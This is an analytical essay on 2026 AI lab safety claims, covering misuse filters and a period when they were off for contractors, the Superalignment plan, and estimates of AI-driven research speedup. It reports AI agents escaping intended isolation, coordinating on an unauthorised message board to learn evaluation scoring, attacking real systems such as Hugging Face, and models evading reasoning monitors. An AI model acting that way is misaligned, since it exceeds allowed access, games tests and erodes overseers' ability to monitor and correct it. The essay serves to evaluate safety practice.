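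The reductions in computation and refusals are better established. The final filters add 3.5% as much computation as the earlier design did, and they refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The researchers compare this refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the improvement was smaller in their own side-by-side comparison, where the earlier design refused 0.073%.

Governments have published little evidence about how well these filters work. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for attacking various versions, but give no results from either.

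In a 2026 document on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic similarly wrote that breaking its cybersecurity filters was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A single successful attack couldn't refute this, since the company had allowed for one. To test the claim, outsiders would need to know how many hours of skilled work Anthropic counted as extremely difficult.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause is stronger evidence of the company's view of its filters than the wording of its technical documents, because holding back a model costs money. It doesn't imply that anyone had broken the filters, since filters that are good enough for one model may not be for a more capable one, where a jailbreak could do more harm.

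### Eleven months without the filters

In all of these tests, people attacked filters that Anthropic had switched on. In August 2026 the company disclosed that some people had used its models without the biological-weapons filters from May 2025, when it introduced them. Most were contractors who chat with the models and rate their answers to produce training data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges before Anthropic fixed the problem in April 2026.

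A setting meant only for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so Anthropic had no record of what the filters would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted help with a weapon.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people whose job was to test the model with dangerous requests, and 62 from everyone else. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the testers' transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

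The testers' transcripts deserve particular attention because Anthropic believes an attacker could probably have got one of those testing jobs before April 2026. If staff drew the 30 from the 378 flagged transcripts, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit for real misuse at 10%, or about 38 transcripts. Sonnet 5 may also have missed some cases. Anthropic still thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. One reason is that most of the conversations were short, whereas the company believes, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated use.

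In February 2026, while the filters were still off for contractors, Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area as "very low". It now says the rating should have been "low", because it hadn't considered the contractor platforms. The people who made the rating were assessing the company's own systems as they were at the time, and had full access to them.

It also shows how little a lab can learn from jailbreak tests about a safeguard's overall reliability. Suppose a lab's filters check 99% of harmful requests and stop 99.9% of those they check. Out of 100,000 harmful requests, 1,000 are never checked and about 99 get past the filters. Making the filters harder to break would barely reduce the total that get through. A smaller problem of this kind had appeared in the 2025 prototype tests, when one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error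 that kept sending text after the filter had flagged it.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that it had other problems of this kind that it didn't know about. It had already found one in April 2026, when an outside tip led it to contractors who had obtained unauthorised access to several models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological filters. The company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

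### Isolated agents and the misalignment rating

Labs also expect to keep models contained while they test dangerous abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had expected the agents to stay isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

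Anthropic started checking its own evaluations two days after OpenAI disclosed the failure, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed the fourth, from January 2026, which the company found in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

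Anthropic's routine monitoring had little chance of catching such cases. ai.rud.is reports that the company checked only 0.2% of the category of internal traffic in which they occurred. If an incident involved 100 requests and the monitor sampled each one independently, there would be an 18% chance of checking at least one of them, and that request might look harmless.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in late July, when it tested models with their usual safeguards removed and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, the models acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

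In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that senior staff disagreed about the decision.

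Neither rating has a stated probability, so they can't be scored, and stating probabilities would hardly help. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, a period without a catastrophe would favour "very low" by only about 0.01 bits. The ratings therefore have to be judged by the arguments for them.

Anthropic's case depends partly on its ability to notice misbehaviour. Mowshowitz objects that the company did not notice its models' unintended internet access until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists several ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

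In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably "low", but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public suggested its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

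The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. If METR is right about why the risk was low, the "low" rating will become harder to defend as the models improve, even if the safeguards stay as good. Anthropic kept that rating for Mythos 5.1, which matched or beat Mythos 5 on its cybersecurity tests.

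## OpenAI's four-year goal for aligning superintelligence

METR rated the risk from Anthropic's models as low mainly because the models had limited abilities. That reason would not apply to superintelligence, so labs will need alignment methods that work on systems far more capable than people. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set itself the goal of finding such methods within four years.

### The goal, the promise and the possible date

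OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said it might not succeed, but was optimistic that a concerted effort could solve the problem.

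OpenAI also promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" and wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". Its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which offered $10 million to outside researchers, gave a looser date, "within the next 10 years". Both statements use only "could", so they are hardly forecasts, but they help explain the deadline. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody knew how much time was left, and that OpenAI had picked an ambitious date it thought it could meet.

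In 2023 labs mostly aligned models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. This stops working when people can't tell which answer is better, as with a million lines of complicated code. OpenAI therefore planned to first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it with huge amounts of compute to help align superintelligence.

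OpenAI first had to make sure it could trust the automated researcher. The team planned to use other AI systems to help people judge the researcher's work, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them.

In a footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that it had done so. This is a better criterion than most the labs have set for their predictions because the company can't declare success by itself, though OpenAI didn't specify there how much of the community had to agree.

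### The odds Leike gave

In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. He gave no probability for succeeding within four years. The host mentioned a play-money prediction market where the chance stood at 15%, and Leike replied that the market's question could be much harder.

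Leike's 85% was his estimate that the plan would eventually succeed, while the market's 15% was for success by 2027, so the two don't conflict. Success by 2027 would also count as eventual success, so his probability for the deadline could consistently have been anything up to 85%. Quoting 85% as his odds of meeting the four-year goal would make him look more overconfident than he was.

Leike also gave two intermediate dates. By July 2025, the team wanted to know which techniques could make an automated researcher trustworthy, so that mostly engineering work remained. By July 2026, it wanted to have mostly finished building one, if models were capable enough. If they weren't, Leike said, the project could take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. A late result would therefore count against the team only if AI had advanced as fast as expected.

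He was optimistic partly because language models already contained a lot of information about what people want, and because human feedback had worked much better than he expected. He also thought that researchers could measure progress on alignment and keep improving, and that judging alignment research is easier than doing it. The last two reasons are the easiest to compare with what has happened since.

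### What the team produced

The team published its best-known result five months after the announcement, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). To study the supervision of superhuman models before any existed, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, including some it got wrong. They trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

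share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and a copy of the student trained with perfect supervision scores 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. A student that repeated all its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

On 22 standard language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reward it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels.

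The other two tests went less well. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, though training through models of intermediate size helped. The third task was predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, a step in how OpenAI aligned its models. Students usually recovered only about 10% on this task, and using intermediate models made no difference.

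Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products. They also described two ways supervising superhuman models could be harder than their experiment. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people would say, and so might learn to repeat human errors. The large models in the experiment already copied some of their supervisors' mistakes.

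Later theory supports this concern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student's performance depends heavily on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and that too much training on weak labels makes the student worse.

This was good work for a new team because it turned a vague worry about the future into an experiment that other researchers could repeat. But it was an early step towards the first part of the plan, and the team lasted only five more months.

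### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. Leike explained that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

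Leike said the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing about six anonymous sources, that the team had never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets, but its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, who then returned. One said the problem had existed from the start.

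OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already answered Leike on X, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

That summer, members of the U.S. Senate wrote to OpenAI to ask about its 20% promise. OpenAI replied that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still keeping the promise.

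OpenAI's reply is partly right. In the announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and had described its work on the safety of current models as separate and additional. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could have kept much of the promise by continuing its existing work.

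The amount was unclear too. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team might have expected 20,000 chips for all four years, or only 5,000. If the company later grew to a million chips, even 20,000 would be 2% of the total.

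If OpenAI left most of the compute for the final year, nobody could prove before July 2027 that it had broken its promise. But few readers of the announcement would have expected that schedule, and a team can't plan four years of research around chips that may not arrive until the final year.

### What automated alignment researchers could do by late 2026

Some of the best evidence that the plan could work comes from research done mostly at Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents as alignment researchers. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had earlier been a main author of the weak-to-strong paper at OpenAI.

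They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up, then trained a small open model for about half an hour and got a score. It could see the other agents' results before trying again. To score above zero, a method had to improve the model's results on every test the agents were working on.

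The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

That comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest between humans and agents.

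In a smaller experiment closer to OpenAI's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result is weak evidence about supervising a far more capable model.

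The agents did well because a test showed them after each attempt whether they had improved. A lot of alignment research has no such test, so someone has to judge whether an idea is promising or an argument is sound. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match or beat that model's score about 4% of the time, and the other models' scores were not clearly distinguishable from guessing.

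Newer studies of research judgment point in both directions.

| Study | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* (2026) | Designed a series of AI experiments on a fixed problem, seeing the results as they went | The best model needed less than half the compute of the best human expert |
| *IdeaTaste* (2026) | Proposed research from the literature up to 2025, for comparison with papers from 2026 | Experts rated the proposals below the human papers, most of all on expected success |

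Models seem to do well when they can run an experiment and see the result, and worse when they have to choose a direction in advance. This matters for Leike's argument that judging research is easier than doing it. The *TASTE* result doesn't refute him, because he was talking partly about people judging AI's work. But his plan also relied on AI to help with the judging, and models don't yet seem good enough at it. Even the human researchers disagreed about almost a quarter of the pairs, after discussing them and discarding those they felt unsure about.

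*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automating alignment research could go wrong even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Automated researchers might produce a convincing case that the next system is safe, with errors that neither they nor people notice. Adding reviewers may not help if they all have the same blind spot. Ten reviewers who each have an independent 30% chance of missing a flaw will all miss it about six times in a million, but ten copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it 30% of the time.

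Checking what models are doing is also getting harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mainly when researchers told them to try. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests. A model can therefore behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to check, which is a problem for OpenAI's plan because it requires both good training and good validation.

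In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It hopes that its automated AI researcher, due in March 2028, can also work on alignment. On that schedule, the first step of the 2023 plan would come eight months after the deadline for the whole plan, and 20 months after the date Leike gave for mostly finishing that step.

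### Scoring a goal after the company drops the plan

OpenAI has seven months left to meet its goal, but there is almost no chance that it will. On the day OpenAI announced the goal, NMorrison (2023) posted the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. The 218 people who have answered put the chance at 1%, and announcing success would be easier than convincing the field.

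Two play-money markets on the site Manifold resolved to "no" in May 2024, before the deadline. *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* depended on the judgment of a well-known pessimist about alignment. Under its rules, it would resolve to "no" if the team dissolved before Yudkowsky thought it had succeeded. The other market was *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*. According to its description, however, the question was whether OpenAI would announce a breakthrough before 2027, and the company still had people who could have made one.

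Counting the dissolution as a failure is fair to the company but less fair to the researchers. Suppose that in July 2023 a member of the team thought there was a 40% chance of success if OpenAI kept supporting the plan, and 2% if it didn't. Suppose they were also 90% sure of that support. Their overall forecast would have been

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 2% = 36.2%

If the goal fails after OpenAI withdraws its support, the failure is almost no evidence about whether the 40% forecast was reasonable, because nobody tested whether the team could succeed with that support. The worse forecast was the 90% chance that the support would last, which gets a Brier score of 0.81.

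OpenAI can't use the same excuse, because it controlled the support. If a goal stopped counting when a lab cancelled the work, a lab could avoid missing any goal by cancelling the work on it. Altman and Brockman may have been right that testing current models teaches more than theorising about future ones, but in that case OpenAI could have publicly replaced the goal and explained why. Leike had told AXRP that the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal.

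| Part of the announcement | Plain verdict | Charitable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical challenges by July 2027 (goal) | Open, but OpenAI dropped the plan and is very unlikely to succeed | Open; the method went largely untested |
| 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 (promise) | Broken, according to Kahn's sources | Unproven until July 2027, if all safety work counts |
| Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | Open, and asserts only a possibility | Open |

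### What Leike and Sutskever could have foreseen

The compute promise was at risk even without a crisis. Nobody could reasonably have predicted in July 2023 that the board would fire Altman that November, or that one of the team's leaders would vote for it. But OpenAI reset its budgets every quarter, so it would have 16 opportunities to cut the team's compute over the four years. Even if the chance of a serious cut were only 5% each quarter, the chance of avoiding one for all four years would have been 44%.

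Leike knew about the commercial pressure. On the AXRP podcast, he described a future in which a lab delays a model that could earn a billion dollars a week because a few experts are still worried, while the pressure to release it keeps growing. He was talking about whether to release a finished system, but a company that wants to launch products also needs chips for them.

Still, Leike told 80,000 Hours he was "pretty confident" that the team could get more than the 20% if it had a good plan for using it. A sceptical listener had asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on capabilities much faster than on alignment. Leike replied that the better comparison was with earlier investment in alignment. He also said the promise, which nobody could force OpenAI to keep, showed the company was serious because it was made voluntarily.

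Leike knew far more about OpenAI than the listener did, but the listener was asking about the right risk. Leike had also just won a public promise from his employer, which made it harder for him to doubt that promise. If OpenAI had published a schedule of how many chips the work would get each quarter, both of them could have seen the shortfall within months.

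## Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own research

Insiders should have a bigger advantage in judging how much AI already speeds up their own work than in predicting what their lab will do in future. The speedup is surprisingly hard to measure, but labs need to know it because their forecasts of automated research start from it, and Anthropic has built it into its safety policy.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

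One of the most careful tests of whether people can judge how much AI speeds up their work took place outside the labs. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose their own tasks. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But according to Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

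The developers in the trial got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work themselves. Their slowdown doesn't show that AI slows down lab staff in 2026, because the trial was small and used the tools of early 2025. Kwa also thinks the slowdown or the misjudgment came partly from inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, AI reduced the original group's time per task by 18% and the new group's by 4%, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours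 with AI but 20 hours without it. Another didn't complete any of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

Leaving out tasks like these can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to two hours but doesn't help with the others. The total falls from 100 hours to 60. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the rest take as long with AI as without it, and the trial finds no effect.

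METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Those who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. Randomised trials therefore became harder to run around the time people started to report very large gains.

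### Speed and value

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, and such estimates were inaccurate in the 2025 trial. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked them separately about speed (how long their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth because of AI).

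The median answer for speed was a threefold gain. For value it was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to finish two tasks in a 40-hour week: an analysis that would have taken 45 hours without AI and a dashboard that would have taken 75. That is 120 hours of work, or three times the speed. If the dashboard is worth only as much as five hours of analysis, the week's work is worth only 1.25 times what it would have been without AI.

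The answers were fairly consistent with one another, which suggests that people had stable opinions but not that the opinions were right. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown among a different group of people. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both were overstating the gain.

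METR's sample may not be typical, since only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than people judging their own work.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic's early surveys were much smaller. For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 staff members estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times their output without AI. Without the highest answer, the mean would have been about 115%. The answers probably varied so much because the respondents were doing very different work or understood the question differently. *wunan's shortform* cites another Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median twofold gain and a mean of more than threefold, so a few high answers probably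 raised the average there too.

Anthropic also asked whether the model could replace a junior researcher. The answers are easier to interpret than a percentage, but in a survey of 16 people, each one is 6% of the total. When METR reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing response to a question as a no.

METR also wanted more finely graded answers, and it thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR said in its May 2026 review that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

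In the next, larger survey, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack about Mythos Preview, and the typical answer was a fourfold gain. Anthropic wrote in the model's April 2026 system card that it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience, but also that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objects that Anthropic never explained what the fourfold figure measured. Employees could therefore have been estimating different things.

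| Question | What "four" would mean |
|---|---|
| How much slower would last week's work have been without AI? | The same tasks would have taken four times as long, including tasks that nobody would have done by hand |
| How much larger would the company have to be to do as well without AI? | It would need four times as many people with the same skills |
| How much faster would everyone have to work for the company to give up AI? | Everyone would have to do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing |

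A fourfold gain is hardest to reach on the third question, because people who think and talk four times as fast don't have to coordinate with three new colleagues. That question is also the most useful for forecasting. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff had gained that much by this measure. If they had, he would have expected AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

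His own guess was about 1.55 times for all work at Anthropic and 1.75 times for research engineering, and he believed well-informed staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

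Greenblatt had little confidence in his estimate, and he had to extrapolate from older models because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos Preview. But he made a good case that the survey couldn't settle the question. He asked Anthropic to publish the survey's wording and say how long people had spent on their answers. He also wanted it to survey employees who understood the different measures, even if they weren't a representative sample.

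### From eight times the code to faster research

Kwa tried to estimate the speed-up without asking anyone. The calculation starts from the eightfold increase in merged code per person that Anthropic had reported. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the rest of their work, and applied a standard economic formula:

researcher's output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

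If the code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. In this formula, each doubling of code raises output by about 41%.

A researcher who did the same tasks as before but coded eight times as fast would need 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the time, making them only 1.8 times as fast overall. Kwa's figure is higher because the formula counts the extra code as having some value, on the assumption that researchers write it only when it is worth their time. Kwa found that the result stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 under a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work. The extreme assumption that research always needs a fixed amount of code is impossible, because staff could then have at most doubled their code, however fast AI wrote it.

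The eightfold figure is the weakest part of the calculation. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and the formula gives a speedup of 2.1 times. Staff may also produce code that contributes little to research, partly because coding with AI is fun. After considering these problems, Kwa settled on a central estimate of about a 2.5-times speedup from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

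Making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research by less than 2.8 times, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt's rough formula for the overall speed-up multiplies the speed-up of staff, raised to the power 0.55, by the growth in computing power for experiments, raised to the power 0.45. If staff become 2.8 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research moves about 1.8 times as fast.

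Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. On that split, improving methods 1.8 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3).

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times |
| Pace of research into better methods | 1.8 times |
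| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.5 times |

The last two rows are very uncertain. Greenblatt considers exponents for staff between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put overall progress at 1.2 to 1.7 times the old pace. But the order of the rows is fairly certain, and it explains how Anthropic could report a fourfold gain for individuals and still be well short of doubling its pace of progress.

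Anthropic estimated in April that doubling its overall progress would require a roughly fortyfold gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Greenblatt thought about 5.3-fold would be enough, and he understood a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, to imply about eightfold. He suspected that the fortyfold figure made sense only if the survey had mostly captured people's general impressions. The disagreement mattered because a lab that expects to need a fortyfold gain will think it has plenty of time left.

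### The threshold that Anthropic set itself

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. AI doing research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

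Anthropic's public and private accounts differed in August 2026. In its published risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

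METR read both versions and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

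The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. But the statement was misleading because it omitted the uncertainty. Readers would have thought Anthropic was confident that the figure was below two, when the company privately thought it might well be above. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any measurement of this kind.

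In this case a lab's public statement understated the speedup, whereas Amodei's remarks had overstated how much code Claude wrote. This may be because the figures served different purposes. A high share of AI-written code advertises the product and supported a forecast Amodei had made, while a doubling of research speed would have met a safety threshold and brought extra monitoring and scrutiny. Both errors could have happened without anyone lying.

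### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Alongside that review, METR published a larger study of whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

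METR had unusually good access, but it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

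The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

After weighing the rest of its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were about 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. AI has improved most on tasks with clear answers, so progress on less clearly defined work could be slower.

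METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the first acceleration in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. By Greenblatt's formula, staff would have to be about 3.8 times as fast to produce that. This is close to the fourfold figure he doubted in the spring, but Anthropic had better models by October, so he may still have been right about Mythos Preview.

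Cotra reached the tenfold estimate differently. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so if better methods alone are to double the pace of overall progress, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this range to two to three times because the size and cause of the acceleration were uncertain. Assuming that researchers and experiments matter equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so staff need a growing speed-up to keep the new pace, which raises the estimate to about ten.

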